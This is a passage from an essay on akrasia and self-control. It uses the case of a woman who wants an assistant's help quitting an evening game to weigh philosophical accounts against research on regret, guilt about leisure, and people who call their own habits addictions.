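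### Is there a rational self underneath?

One might reply that what Nadia would choose if she thought clearly settles whether her judgment or her habit is mistaken. Many behavioural economists reason this way. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein recommend "nudges", changes in how options are presented that steer people without forbidding anything. They say nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". To identify mistakes, they ask what a person would have decided with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

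Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this view assumes a perfectly rational person trapped inside a psychological shell. Nobody has explained the psychology of this inner person. When someone's choices are inconsistent, that doesn't by itself show which of them the inner person would have made.

They illustrate this with two experiments. In one, students who had just received a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12 when the experimenters offered to buy it back. Other students, who chose between a mug and money, valued it at $3.12. The two groups faced the same final outcomes, so it seems irrational for one figure to be more than twice the other. But we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

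In the other experiment, workers chose a snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, than if they chose after lunch. This was true even when the delivery time was the same. The workers who had just eaten were not necessarily thinking more clearly, because people who have just eaten can underestimate how much a hungry person will enjoy a Mars bar, just as hungry people can overestimate it.

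Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. If confusing tariffs lead a household to pay more than it needs to for electricity, we can call that a mistake without speculating about the household's true preferences, because paying less for the same electricity is better. No similar price comparison can settle which way of spending her evenings is better for Nadia.

The condition of "complete self-control" in Thaler and Sunstein's test is also a problem. Self-control usually means doing what one has judged best when one is inclined to do something else. If so, imagining Nadia with complete self-control means imagining that her judgment takes priority over her habit, which is the point in dispute.

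Thoma (2020) calls this criticism powerful. It is strongest against anyone who infers directly from the conflict between Nadia's choices that her calmer choice is the true one. It doesn't rule out a fact about which evening would be better for her. Arpaly could agree that inconsistency doesn't identify the mistake and still look for it by asking how well each side fits Nadia's other beliefs and desires. Sugden (2006) asks whether economists could skip this search and respect people's actual preferences, even ones that are incoherent and that nobody has thought about much.

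### Sebo's two best judgments

Sebo, in *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia*, proposes that a person can hold two best judgments at the same time. His example is someone who cares a bit more about her career when she is at work and a bit more about her family when she is at home. At home she would like to leave for work at ten. Her "work self" would prefer an earlier start, and nine o'clock is a fair compromise. Sebo thinks akrasia can then arise as follows:

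1. She has somewhat different beliefs and desires in different situations.
2. She has a general picture of herself, which averages over those situations, and a narrower picture of herself as she is in the present one.
3. This morning she judges that leaving at nine is best for "me", and that leaving at ten is best for "the part of me currently in control".
4. She leaves at ten.

She has acted intentionally against a judgment she held at the time, and that judgment is the more comprehensive of the two. On Davidson's account, she would be ignoring some of her own reasons. Sebo thinks she is acting on all the reasons of her present self, but only some of the reasons of the larger person it belongs to. He compares her to someone who thinks *we* have most reason to move to California, but *I* have most reason to get us to move to New York. She may be selfish without being confused, so Sebo concludes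 that akrasia can be rational even if neither judgment is mistaken. This goes further than Arpaly's defence of Emily.

This doesn't excuse every lapse. A person's selves have to live together, so whichever is in control usually has a strong reason to go along with the compromise. Sebo thinks a "drinking self" that never does so may be acting rationally but is treating the others selfishly, and they may be justified in asking a friend to take away the car keys. He adds that a good self, like a good family member, doesn't have to give way every time.

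A defender of Davidson will say that the narrower judgment is based on only some of the reasons, so it isn't a best judgment. Sebo anticipates this objection and answers that the judgment covers everything that matters from the standpoint of the present self, while the "person as a whole" is an abstraction. Many people will find this hard to accept. When you are at home at eight in the morning and running late for work, it seems odd to regard yourself as a part of a person, and odder to regard that person as an abstraction, since she will have to explain to your boss why you are late.

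His theory is useful in Nadia's case even if one doubts the details. The comprehensive judgment is supposed to be a fair compromise that gives weight to what she values while she is playing. Her opinion at eleven o'clock that the hour is wasted gives no weight to that, so it may be another partial judgment, and she may not yet have formed the comprehensive one.

### Disavowal as other people's opinion

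A more sceptical possibility is that Nadia has only one judgment, that playing is fine, and that her disavowal repeats what other people think. R. M. Hare's "inverted-commas" use of "ought" allows for this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hare thought that we judge what we ought to do in order to answer the question "What shall I do?", and that only something like a command to oneself, such as "Let me stop playing", can answer it. He also thought that nobody sincerely accepts such a command without carrying it out, if the time has come and she is able to. On this view, if Nadia is able to stop and keeps playing, she doesn't really judge that she ought to stop. When she says that she ought to, she is referring to other people's values.

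Sebo points out that his theory has the same structure as Hare's. Hare's speaker contrasts what she values with what her community values, while Sebo's contrasts her present self with a community of her own selves. That difference would explain why people who act akratically feel they have let themselves down, not just their neighbours.

Economists often reach Hare's conclusion for a different reason. Many of them trust what people do more than what they say, because people tend to give answers that others will approve of, which survey researchers call "social desirability bias." Nadia gives up nothing by calling her game a waste of time, and saying so makes her sound conscientious, but she spends most of her evenings playing it.

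Thaler and Sunstein observe that hardly anyone makes a New Year's resolution to smoke more cigarettes, and take this as a sign that people want help with smoking less. But people often announce their resolutions, and nobody gets much credit for resolving to watch more television. *Taking the New Year's Resolution Test seriously* reports a study that asked people for such judgments directly. Judgments in favour of spontaneity were about as frequent and as strong as judgments in favour of self-control. So the one-sidedness of resolutions may reflect what people think is worth announcing more than what they want.

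A similar question came up in a dispute about healthy living. Sugden (2016) argues that Thaler and Sunstein use "as judged by themselves" in two senses, a broad one that hardly rules out paternalism and a more meaningful one that covers far fewer cases. Sunstein (2017) replies that whether people want nudges towards healthy lifestyles is an empirical question, and that evidence from numerous countries shows that they do. The reply is reasonable for public policy, but a person can approve of putting fruit at the front of the canteen because it would be good for her colleagues and still want cake herself.

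Social pressure can also affect what people do, as well as what they say. Schelling worries that if the law enforced vows, judges, employers and spouses would start to demand them, and people would give up their freedom "voluntarily". On a smaller scale, Nadia may have a partner who sighs whenever she picks up her tablet.

The sceptical reading has limits. Nadia's request for a strict plan is also an action. If her evenings are evidence that she prefers to play, her request is evidence that she would like to be unable to, and Schelling says he would even pay extra to have the television disconnected. She also made the request to an assistant, with no friends present to impress. Even if she picked up her opinion from others, it may be hers by now, as most of our opinions are. An assistant could ask whether she would still want to quit if nobody ever found out either way. If she says no, the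 inverted-commas reading becomes much more plausible.

### What an adviser could still refuse

The main objection to treating the judgment and the habit as equals is that an adviser would have no grounds for refusing a request from either. If a smoker asked him to throw away the cigarettes in the morning and to buy more at night, he would have to do both. If a dangerously thin woman asked him for a stricter diet, he couldn't object that the request came from the side of her that shouldn't take priority.

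This objection is more serious for Schelling than for Cowen. Cowen denies that the rule-oriented self deserves to win just because it is rule-oriented, but he still asks what would be good for the person, so he can refuse to help someone drink or starve. Schelling doubts that we can make the comparison. He does point out that bystanders have interests too, so he has a reason to keep a violent man sober whichever self is the real one. But Nadia's game harms nobody else, and the question is whether it is good for her. Defenders of the view have three replies for a case like hers.

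The simplest approach is to serve whatever choice she is making now. Sugden (2018), in *Paternalism and Entrepreneurship*, starts from models that divide a person into a Planner, who sets policy, and Doers, who act at each moment. He defines the continuing person as all her Doers together. He argues that entrepreneurs serve this person well by anticipating what she will want when the time comes, regardless of what she prefers as a Planner. An assistant that did the same would write Nadia's plan at eleven. If she asked at eight the next evening which crops to plant, it would tell her without mentioning the plan.

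This treats both sides alike, but it makes the assistant useless for keeping a resolution. If Nadia asks it at eleven to refuse all farming questions tomorrow, it will give way as soon as she changes her mind. The law is similar. As Schelling puts it, Dr. Jekyll can ask to be locked up, but when Mr. Hyde says "let me out", the people holding him have to let him out. But the law sometimes imposes a delay, as with marriage licences. Nadia and the assistant could likewise agree that she may drop the plan only in the morning.

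An adviser could instead help the two sides negotiate an agreement. Schelling mentions the idea of giving each self an attorney to negotiate on its behalf, because the two are never present together. Cowen thinks that people manage themselves best by coordinating their conflicting impulses, as a good manager coordinates a firm. *How the market responds to dynamically inconsistent preferences* describes markets as helping a person's selves to trade with each other. To represent both sides fairly, the assistant would need to hear from each, so it could ask Nadia to describe a good evening just before she plays and again at eleven. Then it might suggest that she play on four evenings a week without apologising for it, keep the other three for the piano, and review the arrangement in a month.

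The weakness of this reply is that a compromise can leave a person worse off. If the hour is harmless and does her good, Nadia gives up three pleasant evenings a week because of a poor argument. And if her disavowal only repeats what her mother thinks of video games, the assistant has helped her compromise with her mother's opinion rather than with her own judgment.

The last reply is to take no side between Nadia's judgment and her habit. An adviser might do so because she has the right to decide how to spend her evenings, or because he doesn't know enough about what is good for her. Learning more about her could remove the second reason but not the first. An assistant that she has asked for a plan can't be completely neutral, because writing one supports her wish to quit, and declining leaves her playing. It can come closest by writing the plan, making it easy to abandon, and telling her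 plainly that it isn't offering an opinion on whether the hour she spends playing is wasted.

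## Is guilt about rest and pleasure a good guide?

An assistant would have less reason to stay neutral about Nadia's evenings if it knew how reliable her guilt was as evidence. Guilt is a good guide if people tend to feel it about harmful pleasures but not harmless ones. If they feel it about both, Nadia's guilt shows that she has a rule against playing, but not whether the rule is good.

### The old dispute over self-denial

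David Hume thought much self-denial was pointless. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he argues that we call a quality a virtue because it is useful or agreeable to the person who has it or to others. Celibacy, fasting, penance and the other "monkish virtues" fail this test because they don't make a man richer, more valuable to society, better company or more able to enjoy himself. Hume thought they also soured people's tempers, so he reclassified them as vices.

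In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Jeremy Bentham describes a "principle of asceticism" that approves of actions to the extent that they reduce happiness. He didn't believe anyone could follow it consistently, but he had a plausible theory about how it began. Some people noticed that certain pleasures, in certain circumstances, led to pains that outweighed them. They then objected to pleasure in general and forgot that they had first objected to the pain.

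If Bentham is right, guilt about pleasure starts as a reasonable response and then spreads too far. Someone who nearly failed her exams at nineteen because of a game may still feel uneasy about games at forty, even though she no longer takes exams.

Other writers have valued discipline much more highly. Max Weber, in *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1905), reports that Puritans such as Richard Baxter considered wasting time one of the worst sins, because every lost hour was taken from work for the glory of God. William James made a secular case for discipline in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). He advised his readers to do something every day or two just because they would rather not, and compared this to paying for insurance, since a person who has practised will cope better when real trouble comes.

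James expects his discipline to bring some benefit, so Hume could agree with him if it does. Someone who values discipline for its own sake could admit that Nadia loses nothing by playing her game and still think less of her for playing it, and no experiment could prove him wrong. But Nadia complains that the hour is *wasted*, which implies that she could have used it for something better, and evidence can bear on that.

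### When people regret work and when they regret pleasure

Most research on self-control assumes that people are shortsighted, give in to pleasure and regret it later. In 2002, the marketing researchers Ran Kivetz and Itamar Simonson argued that some consumers have the opposite problem, which they called hyperopia, the medical term for farsightedness. Hyperopic people deny themselves pleasure so often that they later regret it, and some of them know this about themselves. When Kivetz and Simonson offered people a choice of rewards, some took a luxury over cash of equal or greater value, explaining that they would only have spent the cash on necessities.

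Kivetz and Anat Keinan then studied what people regret. The detailed figures below come from their seven-study manuscript, *Repenting Hyperopia* (Keinan and Kivetz). The article published under the same title (Kivetz and Keinan, 2006) makes the same argument with a somewhat different set of studies. The manuscript's last three studies appeared separately in 2008.

In the first study, each participant read about two people who had faced the same choice. One had chosen the pleasant option and the other the responsible one. Some participants read that this had happened the day before, and others that it had happened years earlier. All participants then rated which person felt more regret now, from 1 (the person who chose pleasure) to 7 (the person who chose responsibly), with 4 meaning equal regret.

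| Choice | Participants | Choice made yesterday | Choice made long ago |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chocolate cake or fruit salad | 124 students | 4.0 | 5.3 (five years) |
| Expensive or cheap cruise | 48 train travellers | 4.0 | 5.1 (twenty years) |
| Celebrating or working | 44 train travellers | 3.3 | 5.1 (twenty years) |

A third group in the cake study read that the choice had happened a year ago, and their average was in between, at 4.6.

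These ratings might only show what people believe about regret. So Keinan and Kivetz asked 63 people in an airport and a city park to recall a real choice they had made between work and pleasure. They randomly assigned each person to recall choosing either work or pleasure, and to recall a choice from either last week or at least five years ago. Those who recalled choosing work regretted it more if it was long ago (3.4 on a seven-point scale, against 2.0 for last week), while those who recalled choosing pleasure regretted it less (1.4 against 2.2). By a rough calculation from the reported statistics, the first difference is about three-quarters of a standard deviation, and the second is slightly smaller.

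In the last study of this kind, Keinan and Kivetz asked 69 students about their university's winter break, either the one that had ended a week earlier or the previous year's. The students rated their agreement with three regrets about having had too little fun, such as not travelling more, and three about having been too lax, such as not studying more. Subtracting the second average from the first gives a score that is positive when people mainly regret missing fun. The average score was −0.5 for the recent break and +0.7 for the previous year's, a difference of about one standard deviation. Keinan and Kivetz also asked 24 alumni at a reunion about their winter breaks forty years earlier. The alumni wished even more strongly that they had indulged themselves.

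### Why the direction changes

Keinan and Kivetz explain this pattern by how two feelings change over time. The indulgence guilt people may feel after choosing pleasure is strong at first but fades, while the sense of missing out they may feel after choosing work lasts or even grows. One evening of work seems harmless because there will be other evenings. Years later, people can see how many evenings they gave up and that some of the opportunities never came back.

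The guilt ratings fit this account well. In the cake study, participants expected the cake eater's guilt to be 3.8 out of 7 after a day and 1.8 after five years. Their ratings of the salad eater's sense of missing out hardly changed. Among the people who recalled their own choices, guilt about pleasure was 3.4 for choices made last week and 1.7 for those made at least five years ago, while the sense of missing out rose from 2.9 to 4.3.

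Keinan and Kivetz also found that most of the effect of time on regret disappeared once they controlled for these feelings. This is weaker support than it sounds, because asking someone whether she regrets having worked through a party is nearly the same as asking whether she missed out, so one answer would probably predict the other anyway.

In a further study, they asked 119 train travellers to imagine choosing between the cake and the salad and say which they would regret more. When asked about regret the next day, 27% named the salad, compared with 78% when asked about regret in five years and 24% when the question didn't mention a time. So people who ask themselves "will I regret this?" seem to think about tomorrow. If an assistant asked Nadia whether she would regret playing tonight, she would probably say how she expects to feel at eleven o'clock.

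### Regret is not the same as harm

These studies make it hard to argue that people always end up regretting their pleasures, but the studies don't show that the pleasures were good for them.

People who recall an old choice and people who recall a recent one are thinking about different kinds of events. If you try to remember choosing work over pleasure last week, you may think of staying late on Tuesday, but for a choice from at least five years ago, you are more likely to think of missing your cousin's wedding, because you have forgotten the ordinary late nights. Regret about work may seem to grow over time partly because people only remember the old choices worth regretting. The winter-break study is less prone to this problem because every student had a break to think about.

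The alumni are also an unusual group, because people who attend a fortieth reunion have probably done reasonably well. It is easier to wish you had spent January skiing if you passed your exams anyway, and a graduate who failed to find work might remember those holidays differently.

Regret also reflects some consequences much better than others. A man who ate salad for years may remember the cakes he turned down, but he can't notice a heart attack that his diet prevented. And guilt can fade even when it was justified. Someone who drove home drunk ten years ago without incident may hardly feel guilty about it now, but it was still a terrible decision.

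Even the people who had chosen work at least five years earlier rated their regret at 3.4, below the middle of the scale. The groups were also small, and some results reach the usual threshold for statistical significance only with a one-tailed test, which checks for a difference only in the predicted direction.

Keinan and Kivetz limit their conclusion to self-control dilemmas, in which the pleasant option has real value and the right choice is unclear. They expect people to go on regretting self-control lapses, in which they know what they should do and fail to do it. One of their examples is staying up to watch television, since nobody later feels deprived because they turned it off. A farming game might be more like late-night television than like a cruise. It may still be worth playing, but Nadia is unlikely to regret at seventy that she didn't play it more.

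### Choosing with the distant future in mind

If people can predict that they will regret working too much, thinking about the distant future might change what they do now. Keinan and Kivetz tested this in *Remedying Hyperopia* (2008). They offered 122 students a choice between two lottery prizes, a $30 drugstore voucher and a year's subscription to a nightlife magazine. Of the students who first predicted which prize they would regret more in ten years, 68% chose the magazine, compared with 34% of those who predicted their regret for the next day and 40% of those who made no prediction.

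Another study examined whether old regrets affect unrelated choices. Students recalled a past choice between work and something more enjoyable, then chose either five dollars or four Swiss truffles as thanks for participating. Of those who recalled choosing work at least five years earlier, 67% took the truffles, compared with 38% of those who recalled choosing work last week. Only 10% of those who recalled choosing pleasure last week took them, but that group had just twenty people.

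The truffle study also measured feelings about the old choices directly. Judges who didn't know the hypothesis rated what the students wrote from −2 (very negative) to +2 (very positive). For choices at least five years old, students who had chosen pleasure averaged 0.9 and those who had chosen work averaged 0.6, so both groups were fairly content. In Columbia Business School's *Let Them Eat Cake*, Kivetz sums up the research by saying that people "felt better in the long run about choosing to indulge", but the difference in this study was small.

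The two field experiments are more realistic. In one, 57 students and university employees on a bus to a shopping mall predicted which they would regret more, buying an expensive item of clothing they loved or a cheaper one that was just as useful. Half predicted how they would feel the next day, and half how they would feel ten years later. On the way back they listed what they had bought. The ten-year group said that 43% of their purchases were things they wanted but didn't need, compared with 26% in the other group. Keinan and Kivetz seem to have counted each item as a separate observation, although one shopper could have bought many of them, so the difference is weaker evidence than it appears.

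In the other field experiment, 74 students predicted their regrets about the coming Thanksgiving weekend and reported afterwards on how they had spent it. Those who had imagined looking back from forty years later spent an average of $134 on shopping, compared with $93 for those who had imagined looking back the following week, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. Independent judges did consider the first group's purchases more pleasurable, and the students in that group reported caring more about having a good time.

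Kastner (2014) independently repeated the lottery study online for *Let Your Older Self Decide*, a diploma thesis at the University of Vienna, using a concert voucher as the pleasant prize. The results were mixed. People who predicted their regret in ten years chose the concert more often than those who made no prediction, but not significantly more often than those who predicted their regret for the next day. They rated the concert as more attractive than either of those groups did. Kastner kept only 81 of her 145 participants, about twenty per group, and used one-tailed tests. Her results are consistent with the original finding but add little to our confidence in it.

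Even if the effect is real, it doesn't follow that the ten-year view is the wise one. None of these experiments tested whether the truffles or the clothes made people better off, and Keinan and Kivetz recommend the ten-year question to companies that sell luxuries. If people answer differently when we change the question, that doesn't show which answer is the mistake, as Infante and colleagues pointed out about the coffee mugs.

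The ten-year question may also mislead because it favours memorable things over things whose benefits are small, regular and easy to forget. People who thought about the distant future often explained their answers by mentioning memories and special experiences. Nobody will remember in ten years what they bought with a drugstore voucher, even if the purchase was useful. The question could make Nadia undervalue her game in the same way, since a restful hour can be good for her without being memorable.

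### How guilt spoils rest

The regret studies measure how people feel after a choice. Guilt during the activity may matter more for Nadia, since it could reduce the benefit she gets from the evening.

Gabriela Tonietto and colleagues studied the belief behind this kind of guilt in "Viewing leisure as wasteful undermines enjoyment" (2021). In one study, 199 students rated how much they enjoyed various leisure activities and how strongly they agreed with statements about leisure, for example that time spent on it is often wasted. Students who agreed more enjoyed their leisure less, whether it was active or passive, alone or with friends. They also tended to be less happy and more depressed, anxious and stressed. In a survey after Halloween, people who thought leisure was wasteful reported enjoying parties less, but the belief made less difference to their enjoyment of activities with a purpose,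 such as taking children trick-or-treating.

These are correlations, and depression could easily cause both the belief and the lack of enjoyment. But it is also quite plausible that the belief itself reduces enjoyment, since it is hard to enjoy a game while thinking about what else you could have done with the hour. If so, Nadia's statement that her evenings are wasted may be partly true *because* she believes it.

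In "Beyond Self-Control" (2021), Katharina Bernecker and Daniela Becker developed a questionnaire that measures how well people can pursue pleasure without being interrupted by thoughts of what they should be doing instead. A typical case is someone who lies down on the sofa and starts thinking about the exercise she isn't getting. People who reported fewer of these intrusions tended to have higher well-being. Bernecker and Becker conclude that both self-control and the ability to enjoy oneself matter for well-being, and that the two don't have to conflict.

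On this view, Nadia's guilt means she spends the hour on the game without getting the rest. She could fix that by quitting or by learning to enjoy the game without guilt. The research suggests that the second option deserves more attention than people in her position usually give it, but not that it is always better. Sometimes people feel guilty while resting because something else does need their attention.

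### Are disciplined people happier?

In "Yes, But Are They Happy?" (2014), Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues found that people with higher trait self-control (a general tendency to control their impulses) reported better moods and greater satisfaction with their lives. The hyperopia research might instead suggest that people with a lot of self-control miss out and end up miserable. The paper's three studies included several hundred adults in total, and in one study participants answered questions at intervals during their daily lives. Part of the explanation seemed to be that people with more self-control had fewer conflicts between their goals, and so spent less of the day fighting temptations.

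This is good evidence against the idea that discipline makes people joyless, but it doesn't show that guilt is a good guide. If disciplined people are happier because they have fewer conflicts, then Nadia, who has the same conflict almost every evening, is missing the main benefit. She could end the conflict by quitting the game or by concluding that it's fine to play.

The research also allows for hyperopia, the inability to stop using self-control. Haws and Poynor (2008), in *Seize the Day! Encouraging Indulgence for the Hyperopic Consumer*, developed a measure of hyperopia as a personality trait and found that it was distinct from high self-control. Good self-control lets a person leave a party at ten when she has a train to catch, but it doesn't make her leave at ten when she has nowhere to be, as a hyperopic person would.

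### Whether indulgence is a failure of self-control

Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as self-control. In *Exerting Self-Control ≠ Sacrificing Pleasure*, Vosgerau, Scopelliti and Huh (2020) reviewed 291 experiments on self-control and food and found that almost all treated choosing the tasty food as a failure or the healthy food as a success. About two-thirds assumed, without checking, that participants valued health over pleasure in the long run.

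Vosgerau and colleagues instead define a choice as a failure of self-control only if it violates a long-term goal that the person considers more important and she expects to regret it. By this definition, someone who eats cake and doesn't want to lose weight hasn't shown a failure of self-control, but a new vegetarian who gives in to grilled chicken has.

Most people seem to agree. When 413 participants read about a man who chose either chocolate cake or fruit salad, only about 14% thought he would see his choice as a self-control failure. A further 805 participants read versions that included his goals. If the man was trying to cut calories and was sure he would regret the cake, 82% called it a failure. If he had no such goal and expected no regret, 9% did. The fruit salad got similar treatment. When a doctor had told him to avoid acidic food, 62% called choosing the salad a failure. (The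 researchers anticipate the objection that these stories practically gave people the answer. They reply that their argument is theoretical and doesn't depend on how people respond.)

They also offered 93 students in Korea a real choice between a pen and a more valuable cinema voucher. For some students the voucher was valid only on the Saturday before exam week, and for others only on the Saturday after. Students expected more regret from taking the voucher if the film was before the exams (4.6 out of 7, against 3.2), and fewer of them took it (53% against 82%). So whether an evening at the cinema is a lapse or a harmless treat can depend on when it happens.

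This definition can also cover hyperopia. For a person who finds it hard to spend money on herself, saving is the temptation, and booking a holiday takes self-control. The impulse Nadia needs to control might be the one to answer emails on a Sunday.

The definition doesn't settle whether Nadia's guilt is right, though. We can use it to judge whether she acted against her own goal, but people can pursue bad goals with excellent self-control. The regret condition is also a problem, because Keinan and Kivetz found that the regret people expect depends on whether they think about tomorrow or five years from now. If Nadia expects to feel bad at eleven o'clock but not in ten years, it isn't clear whether she meets the condition.

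Vosgerau and colleagues' distinction between guilt and regret is more helpful. Guilt is the feeling of having broken a moral standard that one accepts, usually by harming someone else. Regret also covers harm to oneself. Nadia's game harms nobody else, so it is a little odd that she feels *guilty* about it. She may be responding to what psychologists call an introjected standard, a rule that a person adopts from others and obeys out of guilt or shame without seeing its point.

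Differences between countries suggest that such standards affect guilt a good deal. Vosgerau and colleagues cite research in which Japanese, Belgian and French people felt less guilt about food than Americans did. Tonietto's team also found that people in France were less likely than Americans to consider leisure wasteful. Cake is about as unhealthy in France as in America, so some of this difference must come from what people have learned to feel guilty about. But the French may also eat smaller portions, in which case some of the extra American guilt is deserved.

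### A calculation with invented numbers

Guilt can be a harm, a warning, or both, as this example shows. The numbers are invented and represent how much an activity adds to or takes away from Nadia's life on a typical evening.

| How she spends the hour | Enjoyment or other benefit | Guilt | Lost sleep | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Game, with guilt | +6 | −4 | 0 | +2 |
| Tidying | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
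| Game, without guilt | +6 | 0 | 0 | +6 |
| Game, with guilt and a hidden sleep cost | +6 | −4 | −7 | −5 |
| Game, without guilt but with the sleep cost | +6 | 0 | −7 | −1 |

If the game has no hidden downside, it is only one point better for Nadia than tidying, even though she feels guilty about it. Dropping the guilt would gain her four points, so in this case the guilt is a much bigger problem than the game.

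Suppose her guilt were −6 instead of −4. The guilty evening would be worth 0, and she would be better off tidying. She would be right to think she should quit, but only because she feels so bad about playing. If she kept a diary, she would see that she felt better on the evenings when she tidied, and she might take this as proof that the game was bad for her. To find out whether the guilt is justified, she has to leave it out and compare the game at +6 with tidying at +1.

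But suppose the game keeps her up later than she realises, and the tiredness lowers her next day by 7 points. Then the game is worse than tidying even without the guilt, and her self-criticism is right. Talking her out of the guilt would make her evenings more pleasant but remove her main reason to stop.

Nadia feels the same enjoyment and guilt in both cases, so she can't tell the cases apart by how she feels while playing. She would have to look at when she falls asleep. Her guilt was a response to the lost sleep only if she would feel less guilty when she lost none. If she would feel just as guilty about a game that ended at seven, her guilt was right by coincidence.

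The calculation leaves some things out. Guilt may limit how much she plays, so that without it one hour becomes three. She may also be unable to drop the guilt even if the table shows that she should. And someone who thinks that learning the piano matters in a way that enjoyment can't make up for will not accept adding everything up on one scale.

### What a long-term study would need to do

To find out whether guilt is a good guide, researchers would need to follow the same people for years and measure more than their regret. They could recruit a thousand or more adults who regularly do something they enjoy but think they should stop, with a mix of habits that look harmless and habits that look harmful. They would first record how guilty each person felt and what that person would do with the time if they quit.

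They would then randomly assign people to three groups. One would get help quitting, another would get help enjoying the habit without guilt, and the third would carry on as before. For at least five years, the researchers would track everyone's mood, sleep, work, money and friendships, along with what the people who quit did instead. They should ask about regret after a week, a year and five years, to see whether it changes direction within the same person, as it seems to when different people are compared. It would also help to ask partners and friends, who may notice harms that the person has missed.

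If guilt is a good guide, the people who felt guiltiest at the start should gain the most from quitting. Testing this would matter more than finding which group did best on average. The researchers would have to separate any such gain from relief, because someone who feels terrible about a harmless habit will probably feel better when she gives it up. They could look at outcomes that depend less on guilt, such as sleep and money, and check whether equally guilty people did just as well when they kept the habit and lost the guilt. If so, it would be reasonable to treat guilt about rest mainly as something to get rid of. If those people slept worse and fell behind at work, it would be reasonable to take Nadia's complaint more seriously, even though she can't yet say what harm the game has done.

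## When a person calls a habit an addiction or a sin

Nadia's complaint that her evenings are wasted is fairly easy to question, but it would be harder to question if she said she was addicted to the game or that playing it was a sin. Calling it an addiction sounds like a diagnosis, and calling it a sin appeals to a rule that an adviser may not share. Whether she is addicted depends on how well she can control the habit and what harm it does, so she can be wrong about it, and other people can sometimes tell. They can't judge whether playing is a sin in the same way.

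### Feeling addicted to Instagram

Psychologists usually describe an addiction by its symptoms, such as trouble controlling the behaviour, cravings, withdrawal, and carrying on despite harm. In a 2025 paper in *Scientific Reports*, Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood compared symptoms like these with people's own opinions of whether they were addicted. Of the 380 American Instagram users they surveyed, 18% at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted and 5% substantially agreed, but only 2% had symptoms that suggested a risk of addiction, according to the publisher's press release, Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025).

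Even if everyone in that 2% also felt addicted, about eight in nine of the people who felt addicted didn't have the symptoms. Some may have been speaking loosely, as people do when they say they are addicted to crisps, but even among those who substantially agreed, at least three in five lacked the symptoms.

Anderson and Wood also tested how the label affects people. According to Nautilus' *You're Probably Not Addicted to Social Media* (2025), they randomly divided 824 daily users into two groups. One group was given a prompt, based on a US Surgeon General's warning, to consider whether their use was addictive. They then rated their control over it and how much they blamed themselves. The other group gave their ratings first. People who had considered addiction before giving their ratings felt less in control, blamed both themselves and the platform more, and had a stronger desire to cut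 down.

So someone who calls herself addicted may feel less in control as a result, and then take that feeling as proof that she was right. But the experiment measured feelings just after a short prompt, so it doesn't show whether the label changes how much people use Instagram. For some users, wanting to cut down may be a good thing.

Anderson and Wood suspect that people pick up the label "addiction" from the news. They counted 4,383 American articles from a three-year period that used the phrase "social media addiction" and 50 that used "social media habit".

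The 2% figure deserves some caution because it represents only about eight of the 380 participants. The participants were also 44 years old on average. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its "addictive" nature* (2025), the psychologist Natalia Martín-María recommends repeating the study with people aged 12 to 30. Younger people may well have more symptoms. *Physical activity and social media addiction* cites a meta-analysis of 51 studies that put the rate among university students at 18.4%. Some of this gap may come from researchers setting different thresholds, since neither of the main diagnostic manuals lists social media addiction as a separate disorder.

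Esther Rincón, who also commented for Science Media Centre Spain, says that clinicians do see very serious cases, including children who are failing at school. She adds that patients rarely come in saying they are addicted to Instagram. They usually come about something else, such as anxiety, and the social media problem emerges later.

If so, some people who need the label don't use it, as Széll, Pócs and colleagues (2026), in *Symptom-based and self-identified pornography involvement*, found in a 2018 survey of Hungarian adults. The researchers asked participants whether they considered themselves addicted to pornography and whether they had each of ten symptoms. They counted four or more symptoms as a disorder.

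| | Four or more symptoms | Fewer than four |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calls himself or herself addicted | 152 | 118 |
| Doesn't | 267 | 8,163 |

Nearly 44% of the people who called themselves addicted fell below the threshold. That makes the label sound almost worthless, but it isn't. By a simple calculation from the table, 56% of the people who called themselves addicted had four or more symptoms, compared with about 3% of everyone else. An adviser who hears "I'm addicted" should take it seriously and then ask about symptoms. (The symptoms are self-reported too, and someone with three of them may still need help.)

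A claim to be addicted to games is easier to check than one about Instagram, because the World Health Organization's diagnostic manual includes gaming disorder. The diagnosis requires impaired control, giving games priority over other activities, and continuing to play despite harm, seriously enough to disrupt a person's life. Nadia reports no harm, so if she is right, she doesn't have the disorder. If she wrongly came to believe that she couldn't stop, she might never try.

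### Moral disapproval and feeling addicted

Many people use pornography while believing that it is wrong. Psychologists call this moral incongruence, which means doing what one believes to be morally wrong, and the distress this causes. Grubbs, Perry and colleagues, in *Pornography Problems Due to Moral Incongruence*, propose that people come to feel addicted in two ways:

- **Dysregulation.** A person loses control of his use, it causes problems, and he notices. If he doesn't notice, it may still make him miserable.
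- **Moral incongruence.** A person disapproves of pornography and uses it anyway, perhaps not very often. He interprets the conflict between his beliefs and his behaviour as a sign that he is addicted. Both the conflict and the belief that he is addicted then distress him.

To test the second pathway, they pooled the correlations from earlier studies. A correlation of 0 means that two things are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly.

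| Correlation with feeling that one has a problem | Samples | People | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moral disapproval, among users | 7 | 3,408 | 0.58 |
| Religiousness | 13 | 6,642 | 0.30 |
| Amount of use | 10 | 5,192 | 0.27 |

Squaring these figures shows that moral disapproval statistically accounts for about a third of the differences between people, and amount of use for 7%. In two groups that researchers followed for a year, disapproval at the start also predicted who would report problems at the end, while amount of use didn't.

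Religious people generally use less pornography, so their distress over it is more striking. Hotchkiss (2021), in *The Relationship Between Sexual Compulsivity, Emotional and Spiritual Distress*, studied 464 people who had sought an assessment for pornography addiction online. The non-religious participants spent more time watching pornography, but the religious ones scored as more compulsive. Grubbs, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Addiction or Transgression?*, found something similar in a sample matched to the American population. The link between how much pornography people used and whether they called themselves addicted was stronger among more religious people.

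The figure of 0.58 is probably too high, because the questionnaire behind it counts distress about pornography as part of having a problem. People who think pornography is wrong will be more distressed about using it, so the two measures overlap.
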